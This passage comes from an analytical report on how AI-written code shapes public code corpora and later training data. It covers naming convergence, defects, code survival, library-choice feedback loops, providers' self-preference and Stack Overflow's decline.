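The same activity can produce very different shares, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten projects each receive 100 commits in a month. In three of them, an agent makes 20 of the 100 commits. An agent commit adds 30 lines and a human commit adds 10, the medians that Robbes and colleagues found in older projects. The agent submits all 60 of its commits in pull requests of three commits each, so it opens 20 pull requests. People commit most of their work directly and open only 30.

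| What the researcher counts | Agent's share |
|---|---|
| Projects that use the agent | 30% |
| Commits | 6% |
| Lines added | 16% |
| Pull requests | 40% |

All four figures are correct, but only the share of lines is close to the definition of s. The figures can't be converted into one another by a fixed rule, because the relation between them depends on how people and agents work. If the developers in the example opened a pull request for every commit, the agent's share of pull requests would fall from 40 to about 2 per cent, though the code would be the same.

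A share of functions leaves out documentation and configuration, but it can include code that a developer accepted from an editor and committed by hand. Pull requests also differ from published code because maintainers reject some of them. GitHub counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, but the 40 per cent figure covers pull requests that agents started, whether or not anyone merged them.

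Most of these methods also treat authorship as a yes-or-no question, but *Debt Behind the AI Boom* notes that people and models often share the work. If a model drafts a function and a developer rewrites half of it, a classifier may label the whole function as machine-written, while a search for signatures may count it as human-written. When maintainers squash a pull request into one commit, Robbes and colleagues count that commit as agent-assisted even if an agent wrote only part of it.

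### From published code to training tokens

The model share covers only new code, but a training set also contains old code. Suppose a corpus has 100 units of human code and grows by 25 units in a year, of which models write 30 per cent. Models have written 7.5 of the 125 units, or 6 per cent. If the corpus instead grew by 150 units and models wrote 80 per cent of them, they would have written 48 per cent of the total. The models' share of the whole corpus therefore depends on how fast the corpus grows as well as on their share of new code.

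The number of commits can rise faster than the amount of code. If an agent commits ten rewrites of a file, a crawl without file histories, such as The Stack v3, gets only one version.

A laboratory's choices also change the model-written share of its training data. Removing near-duplicates could lower that share if models repeat the same templates in many projects, while a filter that favours tidy, well-commented files could raise it. Laboratories also decide how many times to train on each source and how much synthetic data to add. Without these details, nobody can calculate the model-written share of training tokens from the model-written share of published code.

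### A range for the model share

According to the best evidence, s was between about 0.1 and 0.3 for Python at the end of 2024, depending on the country. A defensible range for new public code in autumn 2026 is 0.3 to 0.8, though this is a judgement based on several indirect measures, not a statistical confidence interval.

The lower end, 0.3, is close to the US share at the end of 2024. Agents have spread quickly since then and now start more than 40 per cent of pull requests. The true share could be below 0.3 only if the classifier overcounted substantially, or if most of the agents' recent work was small, rejected or private. The figure of 6.7 per cent of commits is consistent with this lower end, because it dates from March and includes only work with a visible trace.

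The upper end of the range is close to what the share would be if agents had made all the additional commits of the past year. Their share of lines could be even higher, because their commits tend to be larger than human ones. But human activity has probably grown too, which makes a value near the top less likely. The middle of the range, about one half, is a reasonable working value, though the share may be well below that in established projects and well above it in new ones.

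In the accumulation model described earlier, the long-run multiple of the calibration error, 1/(1−s), rises from about 1.4 at the lower end of the range to 5 at the upper end, so the range is wide enough to matter for the theory.

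## Changes in naming, reuse and defects in public code

If models write a third or more of new public code, their coding patterns should be visible in the corpus. Researchers have looked for them in names, repeated code, defects and security flaws. Names have clearly changed, but the evidence on defects is mixed, and few of the studies can show whether models caused what they measured.

### Names and other conventions

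Python programmers usually join the words of a name in snake_case, as in *fetch_stock*, while Java programmers prefer camelCase, as in *fetchStock*. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, tracked such forms in 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to arXiv papers from 2020 to 2025. They averaged within each repository first so that a few large projects could not dominate the result. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7 per cent in early 2023 to 49.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

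To find out whether models favour the same forms, the researchers had models solve contest problems and compared the results with solutions people had submitted to the same problems before 2020. The models used more snake_case and longer names than people did. Most also avoided single-letter variable names, which became rarer on GitHub too.

Other features fit less well. Fewer naming patterns had a clear trend in C and C++ than in Python. The models' Python solutions had more branches than the human ones, but the GitHub code had no clear trend towards more branches. Contest programmers also work in a hurry and like short names, so almost any move towards tidier code would look like a move towards the models.

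*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* covers about 1.09 million repositories in six languages, including ordinary projects as well as research code. The researchers described each repository by 27 naming features, such as the average length of its function names, and measured the average distance between repositories created in the same quarter. In Python, this distance fell by 19.7 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It also ended lower in the other languages, but the pattern varied. In TypeScript, for example, it had been rising for years before it dropped sharply.

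Among repositories created in September 2025, the study also compared those whose commit messages mentioned a model or assistant with those whose messages did not. Names were longer in the first group in all six languages. The first group also used the form already dominant in each language more often. In Python, 80.2 per cent of its function names were in snake_case, against 73.2 per cent in the other group. In Java, 85.6 per cent were in camelCase, against 77.8 per cent. This pattern would be expected if assistants pick the most likely option too often, which is the source of calibration error described earlier. Another possible explanation is that developers who mention their tools in commit messages follow conventions more closely anyway.

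Human influence on names has not disappeared. In a network of nine million people, two users were linked if they had pushed code to the same repository. In every language except Rust, projects used more similar names when their owners were directly linked than when they were two steps apart, and more similar names at two steps than at three. This order persisted even as names became more similar at every network distance. If everyone took names from the same few models, network distance should have stopped mattering. However, collaborators may also use similar names because they work on similar projects or share code.

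Programs can become more alike in naming without becoming more alike in what they do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) measured the two kinds of similarity separately in 61,565 submissions to contests on Kaggle, where people compete on the same machine-learning task. One measure compared the literal words and symbols in the code. The other used an embedding model, which places programs close together if they do similar things. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, submissions to the same contest have become more alike in wording, but the similarity of their approaches has not changed significantly. The convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading and plotting data, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

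The most striking change was in the random seed, a number that programmers set so that a program makes the same random choices every time. Many choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. About 42 per cent of submissions with a seed used this value when ChatGPT came out, and 91.9 per cent did in May 2026. The share was already rising before that release, but it rose much faster afterwards. Burtch suggests that people specify the choices they care about, such as the algorithm, and leave the rest to the model's defaults. Approaches might converge more in routine work, which rewards originality less than contests do.

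### Copied and rewritten code

Programmers try to avoid having the same logic in several places, because they may later fix one copy and miss the others. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tested whether agents do the same. For each pull request, they compared every new function with the functions already in the project and recorded the highest similarity. They measured similarity with an embedding model so that functions with the same purpose but different wording would still count. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

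This result comes from 617 pull requests in a single repository, crewAI. The score is also a maximum, so a pull request that adds many functions is more likely to score high than one that adds few, even if their functions are equally original. In a wider sample of 3,858 Python pull requests, agents and people added almost the same number of lines on average, and conventional measures of complexity barely differed. If anything, reviewers were slightly more positive about the agents' work.

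*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* seems to contradict this. It compares code that developers had labelled as AI-generated with human code of similar size from the same repository, in the same language, written before the project's first visible use of AI. Copies of passages from other files made up 26.6 per cent of the human code and 13.2 per cent of the AI-labelled code.

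Both results can be true, because the second study searched for matching text. A person who needs an existing function again may paste it, while a model may write a new version. Removing near-duplicates catches pasted code more easily than rewritten code, so if models replace copying with rewriting, more of the repetition in public code will remain in training sets.

### Defects

In the same matched comparison, CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known patterns of error, raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI-labelled code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. The overall rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.52. AI-labelled code had a higher rate of high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and a lower rate in C++, Java and Python. Most structural differences were very small, though the AI-labelled files contained more comments.

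These numbers come from code that developers chose to keep and were willing to label, which may make the models look better than they are. The human code was also older, and a project's standards can improve over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* follows individual commits instead. It identified 6,699 repositories with AI-authored commits and analysed 302,579 commits from 6,299 of them. It ran checking tools on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted a problem as introduced only if it was on a line the commit had changed. About 9 per cent of the commits introduced at least one problem, and together they introduced 484,366 problems.

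Of these problems, 89 per cent were code smells, meaning code that works but is hard to maintain. The AI commits removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). However, they added more errors in program behaviour than they fixed, and about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed. All 28,931 behaviour errors came from just 1,650 commits, and most were references to undefined variables.

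Of the introduced problems, 22.7 per cent were still present in the latest versions of the projects. The rate was 21.3 per cent for problems less than three months old and 22.8 per cent for those older than nine months. This could mean that developers fix most problems early and leave the rest, but the older commits also came from different tools and projects. The researchers did not compare the commits with human ones because they could not be sure that unlabelled commits were written without AI. The study therefore does not show that people would have introduced fewer problems or fixed them sooner.

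A third design compares whole projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers 806 repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 1,380 similar ones that did not. Its difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. After adoption, warnings from checking tools rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 41 per cent, and both increases lasted. Lines added grew three- to fivefold in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months.

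A project that grows can collect more warnings even if each line is as good as before, so the increase in warnings is compatible with the lower alert rate in the matched comparison. The rise in complexity is harder to explain this way, since it remained after the researchers accounted for the pace of development. For a training set, the rate per line matters more than the total. If models wrote 30 per cent of a corpus at the alert rates above, the overall rate would fall from 13.6 to 12.5 per thousand lines, while the rate of high-risk alerts would hardly change.

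Xu and colleagues also reported a decline in estimated bugs on GitHub after early 2023, but they calculated the estimate with a formula based on the number of operators and operands in a file. They did not look for actual bugs, so the decline is stronger evidence of a change in style than of better code.

### Security flaws

*AI Code in the Wild* links code to publicly reported vulnerabilities. Flaws in code that its detector flagged as AI-generated were about as severe as flaws in other code, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. More of the flaws in flagged code were reachable over a network (86.8 against 80.8 per cent). Flagged code was also overrepresented in some kinds of flaw, such as improperly escaped output and weak cryptography.

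The attribution behind these figures is weak. On a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, the detector was right 72 per cent of the time, and its reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 29 per cent of the human files. If models had written a tenth of the files in the study, only about 22 per cent of the flagged files would be AI-written, and the study would mostly be comparing human code with human code. The detector also attributed to AI 60 to 68 per cent of contributions from 2022, when assistants were still new.

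The difference in network exposure may simply arise because the detector recognises modern web code, whose flaws are usually reachable over a network. Such a detector could do fairly well on the test set, where web and application code made up 56 per cent of the AI files but 26 per cent of the human ones, which dated from 2008 to 2010. The paper is also inconsistent about whether AI has a larger share of vulnerability introductions or of fixes. In the breakdown by language, AI's share of introductions is larger in every language, but in the analysis over time, its share of fixes is usually larger.

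### How long agents' code survives

The longer code survives, the more likely it is to be in a later crawl. Studies of code survival disagree. To find out why, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analyzed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. For example, they varied how they tracked a line through later edits and whether they counted lines or pull requests.

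Lines written by agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human lines, and the choice of method affected only the size of the difference. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the method. When the calculation treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that people or tools changed Devin's lines sooner than human lines. But a single commit often changes hundreds of lines. When the calculation allowed for this by grouping lines by repository, only three of the 22 analyses found that difference, no more than chance would produce. Comparisons within the same repository found no difference.

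*Will It Survive?* (2026), also based on 215 repositories from the AIDev dataset, found no sign that developers change agents' code sooner than human code in the same projects. Its result for supervised assistants depends on giving every pull request equal weight. Otherwise, a few very large ones can determine the outcome.

Rahman and colleagues also discuss a rival study by Xia and Miller, which found that agents' lines were about as likely to be replaced as human lines but received corrective changes at a 49 per cent higher rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied that design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified changes as corrections. Rules that search commit messages for words such as "fix" agreed poorly with human judgement, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agree with each other. The matched comparison above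 found slightly more follow-up fixes to AI-labelled code within 90 days, but it has the same weakness because it identified fixes by such keywords.

Longer survival does not necessarily indicate quality, since developers may leave a line alone because it works or because nobody feels responsible for code that an agent wrote. In both cases the line stays in the corpus, so the model-written share of a later crawl can be higher than the model-written share of new code.

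### Whether models caused the changes

These changes could come from code that models wrote, from imitation or from an older trend. The table lists which of these explanations each comparison makes unlikely and which it leaves open.

| Study | Makes unlikely | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A shift confined to a few large projects | All three explanations |
| *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* | A shift confined to research code or to one language | All three, and differences between kinds of project |
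| Burtch | A steady older trend, or an influx of new competitors | Whether models wrote the code or people copied them |
| *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* | Differences between projects | Improvement over time, and selective labelling |
| He and colleagues, on Cursor | A trend common to similar projects | Other changes that adopters made at the same time |
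| Rahman and colleagues | Differences between projects, and accidents of method | Differences between the tasks that agents and people do |

An older trend could plausibly explain the naming results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes began before language models spread, and argue only that models probably accelerated them. Python's official style guide has long recommended snake_case, so a slow rise in its use would not be surprising. The fall in naming diversity is harder to attribute to a single older trend, because it followed periods of stability or growth in several languages. But the researchers analysed each project's current code and grouped projects by creation date. About a third of the projects had their latest commit in a different quarter, so later edits can be counted under the quarter when the project was created.

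Burtch goes further by estimating the trend before ChatGPT and testing whether it changed afterwards. He also follows people who had competed before ChatGPT's release, so newcomers can't explain the results. These people's code moved closer to their competitors' by 0.032, a small change given that the average distance had been about 0.78, while their approaches stayed as varied as before. Submissions whose comments looked AI-written were more likely to use the seed 42, even when Burtch compared submissions by the same person and within the same contest. Contests with more such comments also had more uniform code and slightly more similar approaches, so it is less certain than the main result suggests that only wording has converged.

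None of these comparisons separates code that models wrote from code that people wrote in a model's style. A rough calculation shows that model-written code alone could account for the rise in snake_case. If people had kept using it for 40.7 per cent of function names and models wrote 30 per cent of the code, models would have had to use it for 71 per cent of their function names to bring the overall figure to 49.8 per cent. If models wrote less than about 15 per cent of the code, they could not have produced the whole rise even by using snake_case for every name. The gap between projects with and without mentions of a model was only seven percentage points, which suggests a much smaller direct effect, although the gap is reduced because both groups contain a mixture of human and model code.

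Studying developers who write some code with an assistant and some without it would give better evidence about imitation. Imitation would be the likely cause if their unaided code also moved towards the model's style after they started using the assistant, while the code of similar developers who never used one did not. The distinction matters because imitation weakens the steadying effect of human code, whereas an unrelated trend does not.

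### Changes that a later model could learn

For a later model, a switch from *fetchStock* to *fetch_stock* is mostly cosmetic, since the program does the same thing. Changes like this are useful for measuring feedback because they are easy to count. More descriptive names and more comments might make code easier to learn from, though none of these studies trained a model to test this. Using 42 as the random seed is nearly harmless in a single program, but if almost everyone uses it, experiments that seem independent may share the same lucky or unlucky random choices.

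Defects that filters miss are a greater concern. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* found 41,374 cases of code that catches every possible error, making this the most common problem. In one example, from the project ArchiveBox, the program ignored the error it caught, so a failure would go unnoticed. Such code compiles, and it can pass tests because it hides failures they might have detected. A filter that only checks whether code compiles would also miss an undefined variable in Python or the obsolete import in *fetch_stock*. Code could have tidier names and fewer minor warnings even if later models learned these patterns and repeated them more often than people do.

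## Library and language choice as a self-reinforcing loop

The choice of a language or library (a package of ready-made code that programs import) matters more than naming style because it can determine how fast a program runs and who can maintain it. Models tend to recommend what is common in their training data, and projects that follow these recommendations make those choices more common in the next training set. Whether one option takes over depends on how much models over-recommend the most popular option relative to its actual use and how often people let models choose.

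### Libraries and languages that models choose

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B. To test library preferences, they used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of practical problems with reference solutions, and left out tasks that named a library used in the solution. Each prompt described a task and ended with the instruction "Choose, import and use at least one external library."

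All eight models most often used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, three established libraries for numerical work, tables and charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not need it. The instruction to use a library could have encouraged this, but stricter and looser versions of the prompt led to similar preferences. Twist and colleagues also cite the 32 to 39 libraries that each model used as a sign of low diversity, though this evidence is weaker because the reference solutions used only 34.

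The models also wrote the first code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. For a database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99 per cent of its answers. For a "backend API web server", 88 per cent of answers used Flask (2010). Only 9 per cent used FastAPI (2018), although it was gaining popularity on GitHub much faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, used FastAPI more often than Flask (48 against 39 per cent).

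The researchers tested language choice by giving the models tasks from six benchmarks without naming a language in the prompt. Each model used Python for 90 to 97 per cent of the problems. The researchers then described five projects that need speed or close control of memory, such as a low-latency trading platform. Compiled languages like C++ and Rust are usually better for such projects, but Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. When asked to rank the best languages for these projects, the models ranked the language they used most first in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

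Popularity alone doesn't explain the preference for Python. GitHub counted 9.26 million new Python repositories in the year to August 2025, slightly fewer than JavaScript's 9.35 million. Python had been growing faster, so it was further behind when laboratories trained these models. On these numbers, even a model that exaggerated the most popular language's share would not choose Python nine times out of ten. Twist and colleagues suspect that laboratories favour Python when they select training data or fine-tune their models.

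### Choices by coding agents

Newer models working as agents are less tied to the most popular tools. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Anthropic's agent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no tool, such as "i need a database, what should i use". They used three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and four new projects. In some categories, the agent nearly always made the same choice, such as Stripe, which made up 91 per cent of its picks for payments. But it never chose Redux or Express, two long-established JavaScript libraries, as its main recommendation.

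Opus 4.6 also never chose some tools that Sonnet 4.5 preferred. To connect a JavaScript project to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79 per cent of picks and the newer Drizzle in the rest, while Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle. These figures come from only about 15 picks per model. Ong and Vikati attribute the change to more recent training data. However, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up by their firm, Amplifying, gives August 2025 as the training cutoff for all three models, so differences in fine-tuning are a more likely cause.

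The follow-up repeated the prompts with Claude Fable 5, which chose Drizzle over Prisma by 13 to 1 and Stripe every time. The model also wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool in 21.4 per cent of picks, compared with 11 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. For caching, this share rose from zero to 57 per cent. If the trend continues, models will have less influence on which library becomes most popular, but public code will contain more separate versions of the same function. Amplifying sells similar tests to tool vendors, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

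In established projects, agents seldom add libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from five agents in 1,832 repositories. About 30 per cent imported a library, but only 1.3 per cent added an outside library that the project had not already listed as a dependency. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than the earlier models had used. But agents mostly import what a project already uses, so this variety may come from the developers' earlier choices. Models probably have more influence in new projects, where most libraries have yet to be chosen.

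### Preference for a provider's own services

Models may also favour services from the company that made them. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 scenarios in which several companies offer comparable services, such as file storage or translation. They tested ten models with ties to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A Google model might use a Google service because most programmers would, so the researchers compared each model with three that had no such ties, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

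In single answers, six of the ten models used their own provider's services significantly more often than the comparison models did. The excess was largest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 percentage points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2. When the models worked as agents and wrote ten files per project, these figures rose to 39.2 and 30.8 points.

An early choice also tended to spread to the rest of the project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90.3 per cent of its choices in four later files with unrelated tasks. Catal and colleagues then gave three models a first file that already used a particular provider. The models mostly chose the same provider in the later files, and did so more often when it was the model's own provider.

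Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) reports similar gaps for tools that AI companies have bought. OpenAI's agent Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27 per cent of 75 answers about switching program features on and off, while Claude Code never did. Claude Code recommended Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, in 63 per cent of 30 answers about running JavaScript, compared with 13 per cent for Codex. But the Claude model's training data ended before that purchase, so its preference for Bun may predate Anthropic's ownership.

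A preference like this acts as a calibration error in the public code corpus, because it pushes the data in one direction regardless of current shares. If several providers' models push towards different services, their effects on the corpus partly cancel out. An individual project can still become dependent on one provider, though Catal and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

### A small model of amplified choice

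The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Two libraries do the same job, and one of them has a share p of current uses. Models make a fraction s of new choices and recommend this library at the rate

f = p^a / (p^a + (1−p)^a)

Recommendations match the existing shares if a is 1 and exaggerate the leader's share if a is above 1. With a = 2, for example, a share of 60 per cent becomes a recommendation rate of 69 per cent.

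One source of exaggeration is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If a model has learned the shares exactly and makes the choice in a single token, it follows this formula with a = 1/temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, the default for several of the models that Twist and colleagues tested, a is about 1.4. That would raise a 60 per cent share to only 64 per cent, so temperature can explain why some models chose Flask every time only if Flask already dominated their training data.

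Suppose that people make the remaining choices independently and pick each library half of the time. If each model trains only on the latest choices, then

p(next) = 0.5(1−s) + s·f

An even split between the two libraries stays even, but it is stable only if s·a is below 1. When the shares are near 0.5, recommendations multiply a small lead by a. Only a fraction s of new choices follow the recommendations, so each round multiplies the lead by s·a. The table shows the results for a = 2 when the first library starts at 60 per cent.

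| Round | Share with s = 0.3 | Share with s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.89 |

At s = 0.3, s·a is 0.6 and the lead fades. At s = 0.8, s·a is 1.6, and the library that starts ahead ends up with about 89 per cent of uses even though people have no preference. If the same library had started at 40 per cent, it would have ended up with about 11 per cent.

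The condition s·a < 1 is the convergence condition εβ/γ < 1 from performative prediction. As in the naming example, β and γ are both 1 with squared error. The sensitivity ε was s there, but amplification raises it to s·a here. When s·a is below 1, retraining is a contraction and always converges to the even split. Above 1, the even split is still performatively stable, but any small lead moves the loop towards one of two other stable points.

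Even very strong exaggeration doesn't guarantee a takeover, because the independent choices limit how far the leader's share can rise. If models always recommend the leader, s·a exceeds 1 for any s, but the leader's share settles at (1+s)/2, which is 65 per cent at s = 0.3.

This limit may not hold if people simply follow the existing shares. The rule then becomes p(next) = (1−s)p + s·f, and any a above 1 pushes the leader's share towards 100 per cent, because f is larger than p whenever p is between one half and 1. A lower s only slows this growth. With a = 2, a library that starts at 60 per cent passes 90 per cent after four rounds at s = 0.8 and after eight at s = 0.3.

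The fraction s in this model can differ from the share of new code that code models write. If a developer asks for FastAPI by name, the developer has chosen the library, even if a code model writes every line. None of the studies above measured a, because that would require knowing each library's share of the training data as well as how often code models recommend it.

### Success rates and the rise of TypeScript

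Popularity can also reinforce itself if models make fewer mistakes with popular tools. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested five models on 3,011 problems from the practice site LeetCode in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on the first attempt in Python, but 24.3 per cent in Erlang and 20.8 per cent in Racket. Most of its failures in those two languages were programs that did not compile.

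The researchers also had coding agents build complete applications. The agents often succeeded within one to three attempts with mainstream frameworks such as Django, but with the newer combination of SolidJS and Actix, many tasks took more than five attempts or failed. A developer who sees this difference has a practical reason to choose the mainstream option, even if the agent recommends neither.

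The disadvantage seems to affect mainly very rare languages. Rust had 38,000 well-known repositories to Python's 185,000, but DeepSeek-V3 still solved 71.2 per cent of the Rust problems. Erlang had only 1,200 such repositories and Racket 450. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from the advantages that popular languages already had, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

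GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* describes a "convenience loop" in the rise of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare the type of value each variable holds. In this loop, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026), developers choose technologies that AI makes easy to use, which creates more training data and makes the AI better at using those technologies.

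In August 2025, TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub, with 2.636 million monthly contributors. According to GitHub, this was about 42,000 more than Python and 1.05 million (66 per cent) more than a year earlier. Python gained about 851,000 contributors (49 per cent), and JavaScript gained 427,000 (25 per cent).

These figures don't fit a loop that simply favours the language with the most contributors. Subtracting the gains from the 2025 totals gives TypeScript about 1.58 million contributors in August 2024, behind Python with 1.74 million and JavaScript with 1.72 million. Recommendations that exaggerated the existing shares would have favoured those two languages.

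GitHub's explanation is that declared types restrict what a model can plausibly write, which makes its code more reliable. That would give TypeScript an advantage even when it was less popular. But most major frontend frameworks now also set up new projects in TypeScript by default, and GitHub describes its activity data as observational. Without a comparison group, the data can't show how much of the growth AI caused.

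### Forces that weaken the loop

Developers can give a model the documentation for a library released after its training data ended. This helps the model use the library once someone has chosen it, but it may not affect the choice. In one version of their test, Catal and colleagues gave models a list of documented alternatives in random order, but the list did not consistently reduce the models' preference for the provider's own services.

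An assistant with web search can find newer tools on its own, though search results may also favour popular ones. None of these studies compared the same model with and without search, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Retraining on recent data also exposes models to new releases, sometimes within a few months. A model may not recommend a library that appears in its training data, but the switch from Prisma to Drizzle shows that defaults can change between closely related models. In the small model above, a laboratory could move the loop from one stable point to the other by raising the smaller library's recommendation rate far enough.

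A coding agent could also install two libraries, try the same task with both and keep the one that works better. Its choice would then depend on test results, an external gate, instead of popularity. So far there is little sign that agents do this. The agents that Catal and colleagues tested favoured their providers more strongly than the same models did in single answers. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents rarely add dependencies partly because they struggle to install packages.

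People who choose their own tools are probably the most dependable check on this loop, provided they don't just copy the most popular choice. Twist and colleagues note that professional developers usually specify a language, while beginners and people who let a model make most technical decisions often do not. Library choice is more exposed to the loop because developers often don't name libraries in their requests.

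### Whether new libraries spread more slowly

The small model shows how the loop could hold back a better newcomer. Suppose an established library has 90 per cent of uses, but people who choose independently now pick the newcomer 60 per cent of the time. With a = 2, the established library's share settles at about 35 per cent if s = 0.3, but at about 86 per cent if s = 0.8.

The evidence on whether this is happening is thin. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) compares the impact of package authors' work before and after ChatGPT's release. Most packages are never used by other packages, and the authorship data end barely three years after the release, so the study could miss a small effect. It also compares only authors active in both periods, so it can't show whether newcomers now find it harder to attract users.

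*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the creation of public software rose sharply around early 2025. This increase doesn't show how quickly a new library gains users. The paper also cites Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications in software marketplaces without a corresponding rise in total use. If more new tools compete for the same attention, each one could spread more slowly even if models had no preferences.

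Some new tools still grow quickly. In GitHub's 2025 figures, the number of developers using Typst, a new typesetting language, more than doubled in a year, while the number of developers on GitHub grew by 23 per cent. Typst had only about 3,600 developers, though, so a small absolute increase meant a high growth rate. The Python package manager *uv* was among the ten projects whose contributor numbers grew fastest. These examples don't show whether the tools would have spread faster without AI.

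A better test would compare similar libraries released shortly before and after a model's training data ended. Only the earlier ones could appear in that data, so a lasting difference in adoption among the model's users would be evidence that models influence which libraries spread.

### Benefits of shared tools

Converging on a few tools also has benefits. Twist and colleagues point out that well-established, actively maintained libraries often make generated code more reliable, and that common choices make projects easier to understand and combine. When many projects share a caching library, its maintainers can fix a flaw once for all of them, rather than developers fixing hundreds of custom caches one by one.

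These benefits depend on continued maintenance. Malo and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Koren and colleagues, which predicts that maintainers get less feedback and fewer rewards when people use open-source code through AI. A library's maintenance could therefore decline while code models still recommend it, because the code that made it popular remains in the training corpus.

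## The decline of Stack Overflow as a source of human answers

Code models influence what people add to the public code corpus by recommending libraries, and they also reduce how much people add. When developers ask an assistant instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the site loses their questions and the answers, comments and votes those questions would have received. The number of new questions on the site has fallen by more than 99 per cent since 2014. The decline began years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so we can't tell from the drop alone how much models contributed.

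### Monthly questions since 2014

Most published counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the tool's figures in August 2026, and KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reported them in late October. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives a count for December 2025 only, and Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) gives one for July 2026 only.

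| Month | PPC Land | KIberblick | Other count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 | | 109,120 | |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 | |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 | 3,862 (Techzine) |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 | |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 | 1,304 (Huxiu) |
| September 2026 | | 969 | |

The counts differ partly because the tool leaves out deleted questions, and people keep deleting questions after a month ends. This would explain why the figure for July 2026 fell from 1,442 in early August to 1,304 in mid-August and 1,175 in late October. Older months have had more time to lose questions, so PPC Land argues that the true decline since 2014 is probably steeper than the counts show.

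Deletion can't explain why KIberblick's later counts for December 2025 and June 2026 are higher than PPC Land's. One of the outlets may have made an error. The difference affects the recent trend, since questions rose by 34 per cent from June to July 2026 in one series and fell by 31 per cent in the other. Counts for incomplete months can also mislead. The database had 808 questions for October 2026 up to the 24th, which would be about 1,040 for the full month at the same rate.

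By November 2022, monthly questions had already fallen by 47 per cent from their peak. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing more questions and closing them faster. Questions rose again when the pandemic forced developers to work from home, then fell faster from June 2020. Around that time, some developers moved to Discord and Telegram groups, according to the same newsletter's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which were closed, got no response or received unexplained negative scores.

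These older causes would probably not have reduced questions so quickly. Questions fell by about 1.7 per cent a month between April 2020, during the pandemic surge, and November 2022, and then by an average of about 10 per cent a month. At the earlier rate, September 2026 would have had around 51,000 questions instead of 969. The share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Some of the fall may have been indirect, because people have less reason to visit or answer once fewer others do.

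### Comparisons with other sites

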